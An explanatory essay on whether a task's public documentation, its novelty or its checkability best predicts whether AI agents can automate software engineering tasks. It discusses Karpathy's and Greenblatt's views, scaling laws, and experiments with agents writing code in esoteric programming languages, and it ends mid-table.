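# Which Software Engineering Tasks Are Hard to Automate: Documentation and Novelty as Predictors

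## The claim that documentation predicts what AI can program

Software engineering covers the planning, writing, testing and upkeep of computer programs. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, now write much of the code, and AI forecasters disagree about which parts of the work will be automated next. A common way to predict this is to sort programming tasks by how much people have already published about them.

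Building a website login and devising a better way to train a neural network are near opposite ends of that ordering. To log in, a visitor types an email address and a password. The server scrambles the password with a standard function, compares the result with the one on file, and sends the browser a token that keeps the visitor signed in. Programmers have built this many thousands of times, and tutorials explain every step. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers little by little until the network makes fewer errors. Manuals describe existing training procedures at length, but they cannot describe improvements that nobody has found yet.

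The claim is that AI can program a login system because login systems are well documented, but cannot program a better training procedure because it would be new. This matters for forecasts of explosive AI progress. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the reasoning behind many of them: AI can already build whole "CRUD" applications (software that creates, reads, updates and deletes records, as most business software does), so a million copies of it inside an AI company could search for improvements to AI itself. If AI can build CRUD applications because so much CRUD code has been published, that ability is poor evidence that it could find those improvements.

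### Language models and coding agents

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a stretch of text. Its developers train it on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet and much of it code, by adjusting the network's numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, told Patel that during training the network picks up knowledge and, separately, acquires general procedures for continuing patterns, including new ones. The training data end at a date called the training cutoff.

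Text can also reach a model later, when a user puts it into the context, the material the model works from while it answers. Far more detail survives in the context than in the weights. Patel calculated that Llama 3, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, can store about 0.07 bits per token of its training text in those weights, while each token in the context takes up about 320 kilobytes of working storage, some 35 million times as much. Karpathy called what the weights hold "a hazy recollection" and compared the context to working memory. A manual pasted in beside the task therefore helps a model in a quite different way from the same manual included in its training text.

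After this first stage, developers usually add reinforcement learning. In Karpathy's example, the model makes a hundred attempts at a maths problem, three of them reach the correct answer, and training makes every step in those three more likely. Karpathy thinks this is crude because it also rewards any wrong turns in a successful attempt. Reinforcement learning works best on checkable tasks, where a computer can easily recognise a correct result, for instance by running tests.

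A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files, run programs and act on the results over many steps. If asked to add a login to a website, it reads the existing code, writes the form and the server code, runs the tests, reads the error message, fixes the code and tries again. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE is short for software engineering) attributes much of agents' recent success to this loop. An agent can write its own test suite and keep improving the program against it for a very long time, so a bad decision rarely ruins the result.

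### Four meanings of "well documented"

People who make the claim usually mean the public record: the code, manuals, papers and discussions that anyone can find and that were therefore probably in a model's training data. The public record on logins is huge, but it does not show what a particular customer wants. A clinic that orders "a login for our patients" has not said, for example, whether a parent may sign in for a child or how long a session may stay open on a shared computer.

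Supplied documentation is explanatory text that someone gives the AI along with the task. It can exist even when nothing about the subject is public. For example, a bank might have its own programming language, which no outsider has ever seen, and a thick manual for new employees. A model would have learned nothing about that language in training, but an engineer can load the manual into the context.

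A specification states what a program must do, in words, in tests or as a working example. It can be complete even when no one knows how to meet it. A company that wants to replace a program whose source code is secret has an excellent specification, because it can run the original to see the right output for any input. Redwood Research judged agents especially good at this kind of replacement. Mathematics has more extreme cases. For example, "multiply two tables of numbers using fewer multiplications than anyone has managed" is a complete specification.

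In the last sense, a task is well documented if it requires little unwritten knowledge, meaning things the people on a project know but have not written down. For example, a payroll program might be written in a popular language and have a good manual, and the request to move it to a new server might be clear. Two engineers know that the program has to finish before the bank's file arrives at four in the morning, but nobody has written this down. Without that knowledge, the move would go wrong even if everything else about the task were in order.

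In real projects, missing public documentation and unwritten knowledge occur together. In MIT's *Can AI really code?* (2025), Alex Gu, a graduate student there, observed that "every company's code base is kind of different and unique", so models trained on public code call functions that do not exist and break company coding rules. Some of these errors come from the missing public record, which supplied documentation can make up for, and some come from unwritten knowledge, which a person has to write down before it can help.

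### A scale of novelty

A task is novel here to the degree that its solution was missing from the public record at the model's training cutoff. "Novel" is therefore the opposite of only one of the four meanings of "documented". A task's novelty doesn't determine whether it comes with a perfect specification or extensive supplied documentation.

It also comes in degrees, and four steps are enough for most purposes:

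1. A new instance of a known problem: the public record holds complete solutions to others just like it.
2. A new combination of known methods: each part is on record, but the parts have not been put to work together in this way.
3. A new method: the problem is known, and the record lacks the idea that solves it or solves it better.
4. A new problem: nobody has yet posed the question.

| Task | Step | What the public record holds |
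|---|---|---|
| A login for a new website | 1 | Many complete solutions |
| A compiler for the language C | 1 | Textbooks and the full source code of several compilers |
| Fitting a published training technique into a company's unusual code | 2 | The technique, but no example of it in such code |
| A procedure that trains neural networks with half the computing | 3 | The problem and many rival procedures |
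| Predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, before the program AlphaFold 2 | 3 | The problem and many known shapes to test against |
| Finding a kind of failure in AI systems that nobody has described, and a way to measure it | 4 | Neither the question nor the answer |

A task's step does not depend on the size of the software. A compiler, which turns the code people write into instructions a machine can run, is large and exacting, yet it is on the lowest step. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Chris Lattner (2026), who built the widely used compiler Clang and is well placed to judge, reviewed a compiler written by Anthropic's model Claude and saw "nothing novel" in it. Protein folding is on step 3, which may surprise people. *Artificial intelligence for science* (2024) counts AlphaFold 2 among successes at what it calls the easy problem of science, solving a problem that people have already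 posed, rather than the hard problem of coming up with one.

The line between steps 3 and 4 matters in practice because current systems do much better when they are given a research question than when they must also find one. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models fixed machine-learning problems with no published solutions and let them design the experiments while a separate agent wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same score. This shows strong work on problems without published solutions, but not necessarily new methods, since good choices among known methods can also save computing. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose their own topics and completed five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers thought the papers were about good enough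 for a workshop and rated their novelty and generality low.

Work is harder to place on a step than the table suggests, especially between steps 2 and 3, because most new methods contain a lot of old ones. *AlphaIdeaBench* (Zhou, Yang et al., 2026) offers a usable rule. A method is new if it makes a non-trivial change to the algorithm or its objective, but not if it only renames a known device. The benchmark scores novelty of method and novelty of problem separately, from 1 to 5. For 94% to 97% of papers, its AI judge came within one point of scores derived from peer reviewers' comments. One point is a generous margin on a five-point scale, and exact matches ran from 43% to 58%. The same model that judged the papers had also turned the reviewers' comments into scores.

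Other results are less encouraging. In *AutoCode* (2025), language models wrote problems for programming contests. They mostly combined known tricks with established types of problem, and their judgements of novelty had almost no correlation with those of human experts. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) calls the measurement of novelty an open problem. Human annotators remain the most reliable way to measure it, but they are too slow for large samples, and the annotators in that work compared each attempt only with the system's earlier attempts, not with everything in the field. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) predicts that experts may never agree on what counts as a new discovery. A scale with stated steps will not end such arguments, but it lets two people find out whether they disagree about the AI or about the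 meaning of "new".

### What it takes to automate a task

"AI can do this" may mean that AI has done it at least once, or that it sometimes succeeds. That is often enough for a mathematical proof or a faster algorithm, because a successful result can be kept and failed attempts use only computing time.

For most engineering, an employer wants reliability, which is a much harder standard to meet. A common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a stated probability. Redwood Research estimated that in March 2026 the horizon at 50% reliability was between a month and several years for software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. For the end of 2026, it predicted a horizon of years to decades at 50% reliability, but only roughly hours or days at 90%. These are one researcher's estimates for a favourable class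 of tasks, but the gap is large enough that two people could disagree about whether the same system can do the same work and both be right, because they assume different levels of reliability. If an agent writes login code correctly nine times in ten, but nobody can tell which versions let unauthorised users in, a programmer still has to read all of them.

The most demanding sense is that the AI works without human direction and at an acceptable cost, which is also a matter of degree. In Redwood Research's largest trials, a person spent an hour or two at the start writing guidance on goals, metrics and tools, and later had to remind the agents of priorities and push them to keep going. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) sets out six levels of autonomy in science. At level 3, a system chooses and runs experiments within a question that people have fixed. At level 4, it poses subsidiary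 questions within a broad field that people have chosen, and it finds important problems for itself only at level 5. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open AI model, makes a similar distinction at the top of its five levels for experimental work. The AI plans and runs successive experiments towards given objectives at level 4 and picks the research questions at level 5.

At their highest levels, autonomy and novelty overlap, because both include choosing the problem. At lower levels they are independent. For example, an agent can write login code unsupervised, and a mathematician can guide a model sentence by sentence to an entirely new method. The best model in TasteVal cost roughly a thirtieth as much per attempt as the human experts, so price is not an obstacle, at least for that kind of work.

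### Who makes the claim

An early version of the claim appeared in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computing professionals. It was that systems that learn from code repositories could not write programs for new machine architectures or programming frameworks, because the repositories do not contain the patterns they would need. This argument is only about what a model learns in training, but a user of today's models can also give the model the new framework's manual.

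In the interview with Patel, Karpathy based the claim on the experience of building nanochat, a small and unusual ChatGPT clone. Karpathy said that agents did well at boilerplate and other code that occurs often on the internet, but that "they're not very good at code that has never been written before", and that writing such code is the whole point of building new models. These observations date from autumn 2025, when the best model Karpathy used was GPT-5 Pro. Grady Booch, IBM's chief scientist for software engineering, made a similar argument in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The third golden age of software engineering* (February 2026). Booch said that the tools were trained mostly on recurring problems and excel at web-based CRUD systems, but that computing extends far beyond those.

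In the same month, Lattner made a claim about a different kind of documentation. Lattner wrote that AI systems "amplify well-structured knowledge while punishing undocumented systems", and told the engineers at Modular, Lattner's company, to treat documentation, clear interfaces and explicit design intent as a practical advantage. This advice concerns the documentation a team supplies and the knowledge it hasn't written down, which it can change in a week, whereas nobody can add to the public record on an invention before it exists. Lattner also held that implementing known abstractions differs from inventing new ones, but cited the difficulty of checking new ones as a reason: "There is no test suite for an idea that does not exist".

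One strong version of the claim concerns only novelty. Cole Wyeth, an AI theorist, wrote in early 2025 that language models had produced no new insight in any science and no theorem that anyone cares about. Abram Demski, another researcher, summarized the view in February 2025: models can use standard methods to solve problems they have not seen, but they cannot do novel research. Under this view, models can do step 1 and perhaps step 2 on the scale above, but none of the later steps. When a reader asked what would count as a novel insight, Wyeth answered that proving any open conjecture would, unless someone had made up the conjecture for that purpose. He said that finding bugs in private code would not count.

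Demski was not convinced, arguing that a model might combine scattered facts into something that no single document contains. Demski cited an experiment in which researchers trained a model only on distances between an unnamed city and other cities, and the model could then identify the city as Paris. People already knew where Paris was, so the experiment shows that models can make such inferences, but not that these lead to discoveries. Demski's other example, of a chemist who got a working fix from a model and could not find it anywhere online, was hearsay. Wyeth has since lost a bet on the pace of AI progress and now expects much faster progress.

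### The strong form and the weak form

These people do not all hold the same thing, and it helps to separate two forms of the claim.

The strong form of the claim is that once you know how well documented a programming task is, its other properties, such as its length or how easily a computer can check the result, add little to a prediction of whether AI can automate it. In this form, AI fails at tasks with little documentation. The weak form is that AI is more likely to automate the better documented of two tasks that are alike in every other important way. Let A be the event that AI automates a task, D how well documented the task is, and X its other properties. The strong form is then P(A | D, X) ≈ P(A | D), with a value near zero when D is low. The weak form is only that P(A | D, X) rises with D when X is fixed.

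Forecasters who expect AI to stall at research need something close to the strong form of the claim, but it is unclear whether any of the people above would endorse it. Lattner gives much of the credit to clear success criteria. Karpathy complained that models could not fit even published techniques into nanochat's unusual code, so they failed even though the techniques were publicly documented. Redwood Research sorts tasks by how easy they are to check and how much they depend on new ideas, and ease of checking is not documentation in any of the four senses.

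The two forms also require different tests. The strong form is false if AI regularly finds new methods for problems whose solutions are easy to check, or regularly fails at well-documented work. Neither finding would refute the weak form, which has to be tested by comparing tasks that differ in documentation and little else. For both forms, someone has to rate the documentation before the AI attempts the task. Otherwise the claim can't be refuted, because a rater can always find something missing from the public record after a failure, or something resembling the answer after a success.

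## Why a public record should help, and what else could explain the pattern

Developers train a language model to reduce its total error in predicting a collection of recorded text. If the collection contains a thousand times as much login code as code for some rare database, errors on login code count about a thousand times as much toward that total, so the model learns login code in finer detail. Most published login code works, so a model that predicts it well can usually write a login that works. By this reasoning, a model's skill at a task should rise with the amount of text about it.

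Researchers describe the effect of more text with an equation called a scaling law. For a model so large that its size is no obstacle, the equation is

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α + L_∞

where L is the average prediction error, D is the number of tokens of training text, and D_c and α are constants that researchers fit to their measurements. L_∞ is the error that would remain even with unlimited text. If α were 0.3, ten times as much text would halve the part of the error above this floor. The gains shrink as text accumulates, so the millionth tutorial on logins adds almost nothing. Having a modest public record instead of none should therefore matter much more than having a huge one instead of a modest one.

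### Evidence from facts and from code

The best evidence that more text causes better answers comes from questions about facts. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents relevant to each of a set of trivia questions. For a question about where the poet Dante was born, these were the documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000, a gain of roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase.

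People who could read the background text did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that rare facts are not harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of the questions. The second model did much worse on the questions that had lost many relevant documents, which suggests that the documents caused the accuracy. When the researchers put the right Wikipedia paragraph into the context, accuracy no longer rose with the number of training documents, so supplied documentation can replace the public record, at least for facts.

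The closest equivalent for code is an experiment in *Scaling Laws for Code* by Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), who trained 420 small models, each on one of seven programming languages, with between 2 and 64 billion tokens of text. Adding text reduced prediction error more effectively than enlarging the model. The languages also differed in how much error would remain regardless of the amount of text. This remaining error was lowest for C# and highest for Python, which the researchers attribute to Python's greater variety of styles. If there are two good ways to write a line, a model can predict one when the text contains the other, and this counts as an error even though the predicted line would have worked. The experiment supports the claim that more text improves prediction, but it did not measure whether better prediction leads to more finished programs.

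Research on APIs, the ready-made functions that programs call, is closer to real programming, though the models tested are small and old. In *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (2024), IBM's Granite-Code-20B wrote valid calls to rarely used cloud functions only 32% of the time, and 59% of its invalid calls were to functions that do not exist. *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (2025) compares 100 calls to outside libraries with 100 calls to functions from an internal Huawei project. Four models with 1.3 to 13 billion weights invented functions in 12.75% of the library cases and 85.25% of the Huawei cases. The models had never seen Huawei's functions, so they could hardly have known the names. A coding agent today would look them up in the project's files.

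There is some weak evidence on the other side. *A Multi-Language Object-Oriented Programming Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025) found that scores did not consistently rise with how widely programmers use a language. Its example is a model that, on its first attempt, solved 2.35% of tasks in PHP and 2.05% in Java, which is more widely used. Both scores are so close to zero that their order means little, and there is also a great deal of public PHP code.

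### The older argument from economics

Economists had a similar theory of automation long before language models. Autor (2014) explained in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* that a programmer had to understand every step of a task before a computer could do it. Computers therefore took over work with explicit rules, such as bookkeeping and filing. Autor considers this kind of automation one of several reasons that sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs fell from 60% of US employment in 1979 to 46% in 2012.

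People could not write down the rules for recognising a bird at a glance, writing a persuasive paragraph or developing a hypothesis, so people kept doing those tasks themselves. Autor named this limit Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell".

Machine learning has weakened this theory about unwritten knowledge. Autor noted in 2014 that machines could infer from human examples the rules that people follow but cannot state. A language model can write a persuasive paragraph because the public record contains millions of them, even though nobody has written down a complete set of rules for writing one. Published code likewise captures much of the skill of the people who wrote it.

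The paradox still applies to knowledge that leaves neither rules nor examples behind. *Why Software Automation Is Hard*, an essay by a programmer with almost 15 years of experience, describes part of a program that needs changes but that the staff have learned to leave alone, because three earlier attempts to change it went badly wrong. The code does not show this history, so a coding agent that reads only the code may well try to change it again.

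More recent writers have replaced the economists' rule with one based on checking results. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that older automation required people to write out the task in detail. It says that a company can now safely hand an AI agent a task, even one nobody could specify in full, if the agent costs less than a worker and people can check the result at an acceptable price. Karpathy's *Verifiability* made the same point about programs, arguing that people can write code to automate tasks they can specify and train neural networks to automate tasks they can verify. If this is right, written rules were a good predictor of automation in the 1980s, and the cost of checking the result is a better one now.

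### How a model can go beyond the record

The argument from training text assumes that a model's skill at a task comes from text about that task. This assumption can fail in three ways.

A model can combine documented methods in ways that nobody has published, and a thousand methods make 499,500 possible pairs. Yang and colleagues also found that training on one programming language can improve a model's predictions in another. They trained models on 64 billion tokens of Java, followed by either the same Java again or 64 billion tokens of C#, a similar language. The error in predicting Java was 0.903 after the repeated Java and 0.718 after the C#. A count of the documents on a task therefore understates how much the public record helps with it. However, most added languages made the models slightly worse at Python. Combining methods also explains success on step 2 of the novelty scale more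 easily than on step 3, where the missing idea may not be a combination of known ones.

If a checker is available, a model can also search through many attempts at a task. If 1% of its attempts work, the chance that at least one of 500 works is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. Without a checker, nobody would know which attempt to keep. An agent can learn from each failure instead of starting again. Sharma (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, found that strong agents adapt to unfamiliar languages partly by running code and using the feedback.

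Search doesn't help if the model would almost never produce the necessary idea, since a checker can only reject wrong answers. Checking also isn't always easier than solving. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) contrasts Sudoku puzzles, which can take extremely long to solve but are quick to check, with tasks such as recalling a fact, where checking an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it. The trivia questions that Kandpal and colleagues used are of this second type, where the public record should matter most, so their results may overstate its importance for software that comes with tests.

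The third way is reinforcement learning, which builds the results of search into the model's weights. The model learns from its own successful attempts, so it can learn solutions that nobody has published. Karpathy lists three requirements: the model must be able to start over, it must be able to make many attempts, and a program must be able to score them. A company can meet these requirements for a task with no public record.

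The public record still matters under reinforcement learning, because a model needs some initial skill to have any successes to learn from. Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, offers a rough formula in which a model's ability at a task is the product of four factors: how easily a computer can verify the task, how much attention developers give it in training, how much data covers it, and how much it is worth economically. (An AI model wrote this summary of Karpathy's talk, which he read and published.) For example, GPT-4 improved at chess, perhaps because OpenAI had added many more chess games to the training data. The formula treats documentation as one cause among several, and developers probably give the most training to popular tasks, which also tend to be well documented.

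### Greenblatt's account

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research offers the most detailed rival explanation of which programming tasks AI does well. His two criteria are whether the work can be checked easily and with few resources, and whether it needs new ideas, meaning ones not already on the internet. He adds that a task becomes quite a bit harder if it depends on an idea that somebody knows but has not made public. The public record matters here only as a source of ideas, so once the necessary ideas are public, the number of tutorials has no further role in his account.

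According to Greenblatt, easy checking helps during both training and use. During training, an AI company can reward correct results automatically and measure whether a change to its methods has made the model better. During use, the agent can keep testing and fixing its work, and several AIs can write the tests independently so that one bad test does not spoil the project.

Being able to check work seems to help AI more at run time than in training. Some tasks have an answer key that the company can use in training but the agent cannot see on the job. Greenblatt judges that AI does much worse on these tasks than on tasks it can check itself, and that performance drops less from there to tasks that are hard for anyone to check. If so, reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain why AI does so well on checkable work.

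A simple model shows why an agent's ability to catch its own mistakes matters so much for long tasks. Suppose that a job has n steps, that the agent gets each step right with probability p, and that one uncorrected mistake ruins the job. If the agent corrects no mistakes, its chance of finishing is pⁿ. At p = 0.99, it has an even chance of finishing a job of about 69 steps. If tests let it catch and repair 95% of its mistakes, only one step in 2,000 leaves an uncorrected mistake, and it has an even chance of finishing a job of about 1,386 steps. Its time horizon is then 20 times as long, although it still makes mistakes at the same rate.

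This happens to be close to Greenblatt's estimate of the real difference. In early 2026, he estimated that the 50% horizon was around 20 times longer on checkable software tasks that need no new ideas than on the tasks that the research group METR uses to measure time horizons. He thought a factor well above 100 was plausible, though he had previously expected about 4. He based this estimate on his own trials and a handful of other demonstrations. Some of them used tasks whose solutions were not on the internet, which is evidence against the idea that the models were only repeating published work.

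In his own trials, Greenblatt gave agents two software projects that he thought would take people between 3 and 30 years. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. One of the resulting programs matched or beat a large commercial product in some respects, but lacked features and had bugs. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best free program of its kind. Both had low-quality code.

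The agents did much worse on an AI research task in which they had to improve something that experts had already heavily optimised. This task was also easy and inexpensive to check, but the agents made only as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to a little over a week. They had trouble finding good ideas, choosing between them and deciding how much time each deserved. They spent most of their effort on small adjustments and wasted time waiting for experiments to finish.

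Greenblatt kept the exact tasks secret and judged the amount of progress himself, so these figures are rough. The agents' experiments were also slow, which could explain part of the difference between the software and research results. Still, both kinds of task were checkable, and the agents did far worse on the kind that needed new ideas. This is evidence against the strong form of the opposite theory, that only checkability matters, and it supports the weak form of the claim about documentation, at least for novelty.

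### How checkability could produce the whole pattern

If well-documented tasks are also easier to check, documentation can appear to cause success when it does nothing. Statisticians call this confounding. Suppose that AI succeeds at 90% of checkable tasks and 30% of others, and that documentation makes no difference to either figure. Suppose also that 80% of documented tasks are checkable but only 20% of undocumented ones are. For 100 tasks of each kind, the results are:

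| | Documented tasks | Undocumented tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable | 72 successes out of 80 | 18 successes out of 20 |
| Not checkable | 6 successes out of 20 | 24 successes out of 80 |
| All | 78 successes out of 100 | 42 successes out of 100 |

AI succeeds at 78% of the documented tasks and 42% of the undocumented ones. The gap of 36 percentage points equals the effect of checkability on the success rate (0.9 − 0.3) multiplied by the difference between the two groups in the share of tasks that are checkable (0.8 − 0.2). Someone who recorded only documentation and success would correctly conclude that documentation is a strong predictor. But writing more manuals would not raise the success rate, because a checkable task with no public record would already be as easy to automate as a documented one such as a login.

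The example also works in reverse. If success depended only on documentation, with the same percentages and equal numbers of each kind of task, checkable tasks would succeed 78% of the time and other tasks 42%. An observer who ignored documentation would then attribute the difference to checkability. Greenblatt's evidence has the same weakness because much of the software that is easy to check is of a familiar kind.

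There are good reasons to expect the two properties to occur together. According to *Why Software Automation Is Hard*, people usually tell an agent what a program should do, which they can test, but often leave out requirements such as accessibility or acceptable loading times. Employees pick up these requirements over the years, and no simple test can settle the trade-offs involved. The public record has a similar bias. *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a review of research on code models, reports that training collections contain more implementations of general algorithms than examples of system architecture, the overall design of a large program. Tests can show that a sorting algorithm is correct, but it may take years of changes to learn whether an architecture was a good choice.

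Comparing documented and undocumented tasks that are equally checkable removes the gap in the table. In practice, raters will misjudge which tasks are checkable, and their mistakes will bring part of the gap back. If they misjudge one task in five at random, the tasks they call checkable will have a success rate of 86% when documented and 60% when undocumented, a false gap of 26 points.

Documentation can also make a task checkable. For example, engineers can use a published standard for a file format to write tests. If an agent then succeeds because of those tests, the documentation helped cause the success, but a comparison that holds checkability fixed would miss this. Researchers would have to include the effect of such tests to measure the full effect of documentation. To learn whether the text helps in any other way, they would have to give the same tests to agents with and without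 the documentation.

### Where the accounts disagree

Two kinds of task can help separate the effect of documentation from the effect of easy checking. Some tasks are well documented but hard to check, such as dividing a large program into parts that later programmers can easily change. Many books cover this, but there is no quick test of the result. Other tasks are undocumented but easy to check, such as finding a faster way to do a calculation when every published method is too slow. A computer can confirm that a new method gives the right result and measure how long it takes.

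| If success depends on | Documented but hard to check | Undocumented but easy to check |
|---|---|---|
| The public record alone | AI succeeds | AI fails |
| Checkability alone | AI often fails | AI succeeds |
| Checkability and the need for new ideas (Greenblatt) | AI manages short tasks but makes lasting mistakes on long ones | AI succeeds where small improvements add up, and makes little progress where it needs a new idea |

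In Greenblatt's account, success on the second kind of task depends on whether the agent can work in small steps. Software made up of many separate pieces suits this approach because the agent can fix one piece at a time. Programs that depend on difficult algorithms, or that need many computers to work at once, are harder to build this way. The account could therefore explain both success and failure on undocumented tasks, so anyone who tests it should decide beforehand which tasks allow gradual progress.

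Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, puts novelty and checkability into a single equation. Let ν be the share of decisions in a project that are new to the agent, and v be how far a computer can check the work, from 0 to 1. The human effort per decision is then

h = ν(1 − 0.8v) + 0.05(1 − v) + 0.02

The first term is the effort of making new decisions, which automatic checks reduce by up to 80%. The second is the effort of checking by hand, and the last is a small, fixed amount of coordination effort. Liang uses 0.1 for a project with low novelty and 0.8 for one with high novelty. With these values, h is 0.04 for familiar work that a computer can check completely and 0.87 for novel work that it cannot check at all. The mixed cases are almost equal, at 0.17 for familiar work without automatic checks and 0.18 for novel work with complete automatic checks.

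These numbers follow from constants Liang assumed, so they are not evidence about real projects. Liang also counts a decision as novel if the agent cannot predict what the person wants, which includes unwritten preferences about ordinary software. But the equation shows that someone could believe documentation and checkability both matter a great deal and still expect AI to need about as much help with one mixed case as the other.

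Greenblatt's trials provide a first, rough comparison. On the AI research task, which was checkable but needed new ideas, the agents made at most a little over a week of progress. On small AI safety projects, which were fairly straightforward but harder to check, they completed work that would take a person between a day and a few weeks. Their main weakness on the safety projects was poor judgement about what to do and whether a result was good. Both results fall far short of the months of work on the large software projects. However, Greenblatt had chosen small safety projects, which limited how much work the agents could complete.

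## Experiments with unfamiliar languages and libraries

The tasks in Greenblatt's trials differed in more than novelty. Researchers can better isolate the effect of the public record by keeping the problem the same and changing the tool the AI has to use. Adding two numbers is the same problem in every programming language, but some languages have tens of thousands of times as much public code as others. The same tests can check the answer in any language, so the answers are equally easy to check. If a model solves a problem in Python but fails to solve it in a rare language, something about the language caused the failure.

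This design tests only part of the claim about documentation. The problems are textbook exercises with many published solutions, though not in the rare language. The results are therefore weak evidence about steps 3 and 4 of the novelty scale, where the idea or the question itself is missing.

### Eighty problems in five strange languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) used five esoteric languages, which people invent as puzzles or jokes and rarely use for real work. Brainfuck has only eight commands, each a single character. A Befunge-98 program is a grid of characters that the computer can read in four directions. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. Unlambda has no variables, only functions that apply to other functions. A Shakespeare program is the script of a play, in which compliments stand for positive numbers and insults for negative ones.

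One of the benchmark's 80 problems is to read two whole numbers, such as "5 7", and print their sum. In Python, one line is enough:

`print(sum(map(int, input().split())))`

One model's first attempt in Brainfuck was:

`,>,[<+>-]<.`

A Brainfuck program works on a row of cells, each holding a small number. The comma reads one character of the input and stores its code in the current cell. The arrows move to the next or previous cell, and plus and minus change the current cell by one. The computer repeats whatever is between the square brackets until the current cell is zero, and the full stop prints the character whose code is in the cell. So this program reads two characters, adds the second code to the first, one unit at a time, and prints the result. Given "5 7", it reads the 5 and the space, whose codes are 53 and 32, and prints the letter U, whose code is 85. A correct program has to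 skip the space, convert digits to numbers, handle minus signs and carrying, and convert the sum back to digits, all with the same eight commands.

Sharma and Chopra put a short manual for the language into every prompt, with the full list of commands and some worked examples. One of the researchers wrote correct programs for most of the problems using only these manuals and an interpreter, so the manuals were enough for at least one person, although the researchers did not test other programmers. A model's program counted as correct only if it printed exactly the right output in all six tests.

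GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript. In the rare languages, the best result was 9 of 80 (11%), which GPT-5.4 achieved in Befunge-98 after up to five rounds of seeing the interpreter's output and revising its program. No model solved a problem in these languages above the easiest of the four difficulty levels.

No model solved any problem in Whitespace. The models kept adding visible characters, even when the prompt told them to print only spaces, tabs and line breaks. The choice of interpreter may have caused some of these failures, because Sharma and Chopra describe Whitespace as ignoring visible characters but used an interpreter that rejected those characters.

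Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised the average score by only 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance. But in *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025), example solutions written by a model and checked by people raised a model's score in a language called Pyth from 17% to 31%. Sharma and Chopra attribute the difference to Pyth's close relation to Python, which gives a model something familiar to connect the examples to.

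### Agents that can run code

In June 2026, Sharma, Sushrut Thorat and Chopra repeated the test, this time with coding agents. They left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. Each agent worked through the 80 problems of a language in one long session. It could edit files, run programs as often as it liked and reuse anything it had written earlier. For each problem, it could submit three answers to six hidden tests, and it was told only how many tests each answer had passed.

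GPT-5.4 now solved 319 of 320 problems, or 99.7%. In the first study, its best method had solved 16 of the same 320, or 5%. The model and its training data were the same both times, so the shortage of published code can't explain the earlier score. Among the other agents, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 66.3%, GPT-5.4 mini 32.5%, Claude Haiku 4.5 24.7% and Kimi K2.5 11.3%. Yet all six score between 73% and 80% on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from Python projects. Working in an unfamiliar language lowered the weaker agents' scores far more than the stronger agents'.

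The strongest agents often used metaprogramming, writing Python programs that generated Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code rather than writing that code by hand. On the problem of adding two numbers, Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck by hand and failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed all six tests.

The longer program was easier to get right because the agent never had to edit it directly. In Python, an agent can name each cell and write a function for printing numbers that it reuses in later problems. In handwritten Brainfuck, it has to track what every cell holds, and one misplaced arrow can break everything after it.

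When Sharma and colleagues forbade metaprogramming, Opus 4.6 solved 27 Brainfuck problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79. Befunge-98 scores also fell sharply. Scores in Whitespace and Shakespeare barely changed because, according to Sharma's summary, the agents were already solving those problems without generators. The generators did not have to be written in Python. Opus 4.6 solved 63 Brainfuck problems with JavaScript generators and 55 with Rust generators, while GPT-5.4 solved 77 and 79.

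The agents succeeded by moving the work into Python, which has an enormous public record, so their success doesn't necessarily contradict the documentation claim. But they came up with this method without being told, and Python can generate text in a company's private language as readily as in Brainfuck. Even without the method, GPT-5.4 solved 29 Brainfuck problems, compared with 5 in the first study, so the freedom to run and revise code helped too.

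Sharma and colleagues then tried to teach the strategy to three weaker agents. Some received written advice, drawn from Opus 4.6's work, to write a generator, build reusable parts and test everything locally. Others also received a small library of helper functions for tasks such as assigning cells and printing decimal numbers, but no solutions to the problems. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 80.

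| Agent | Language | No help | Written advice | Helper library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
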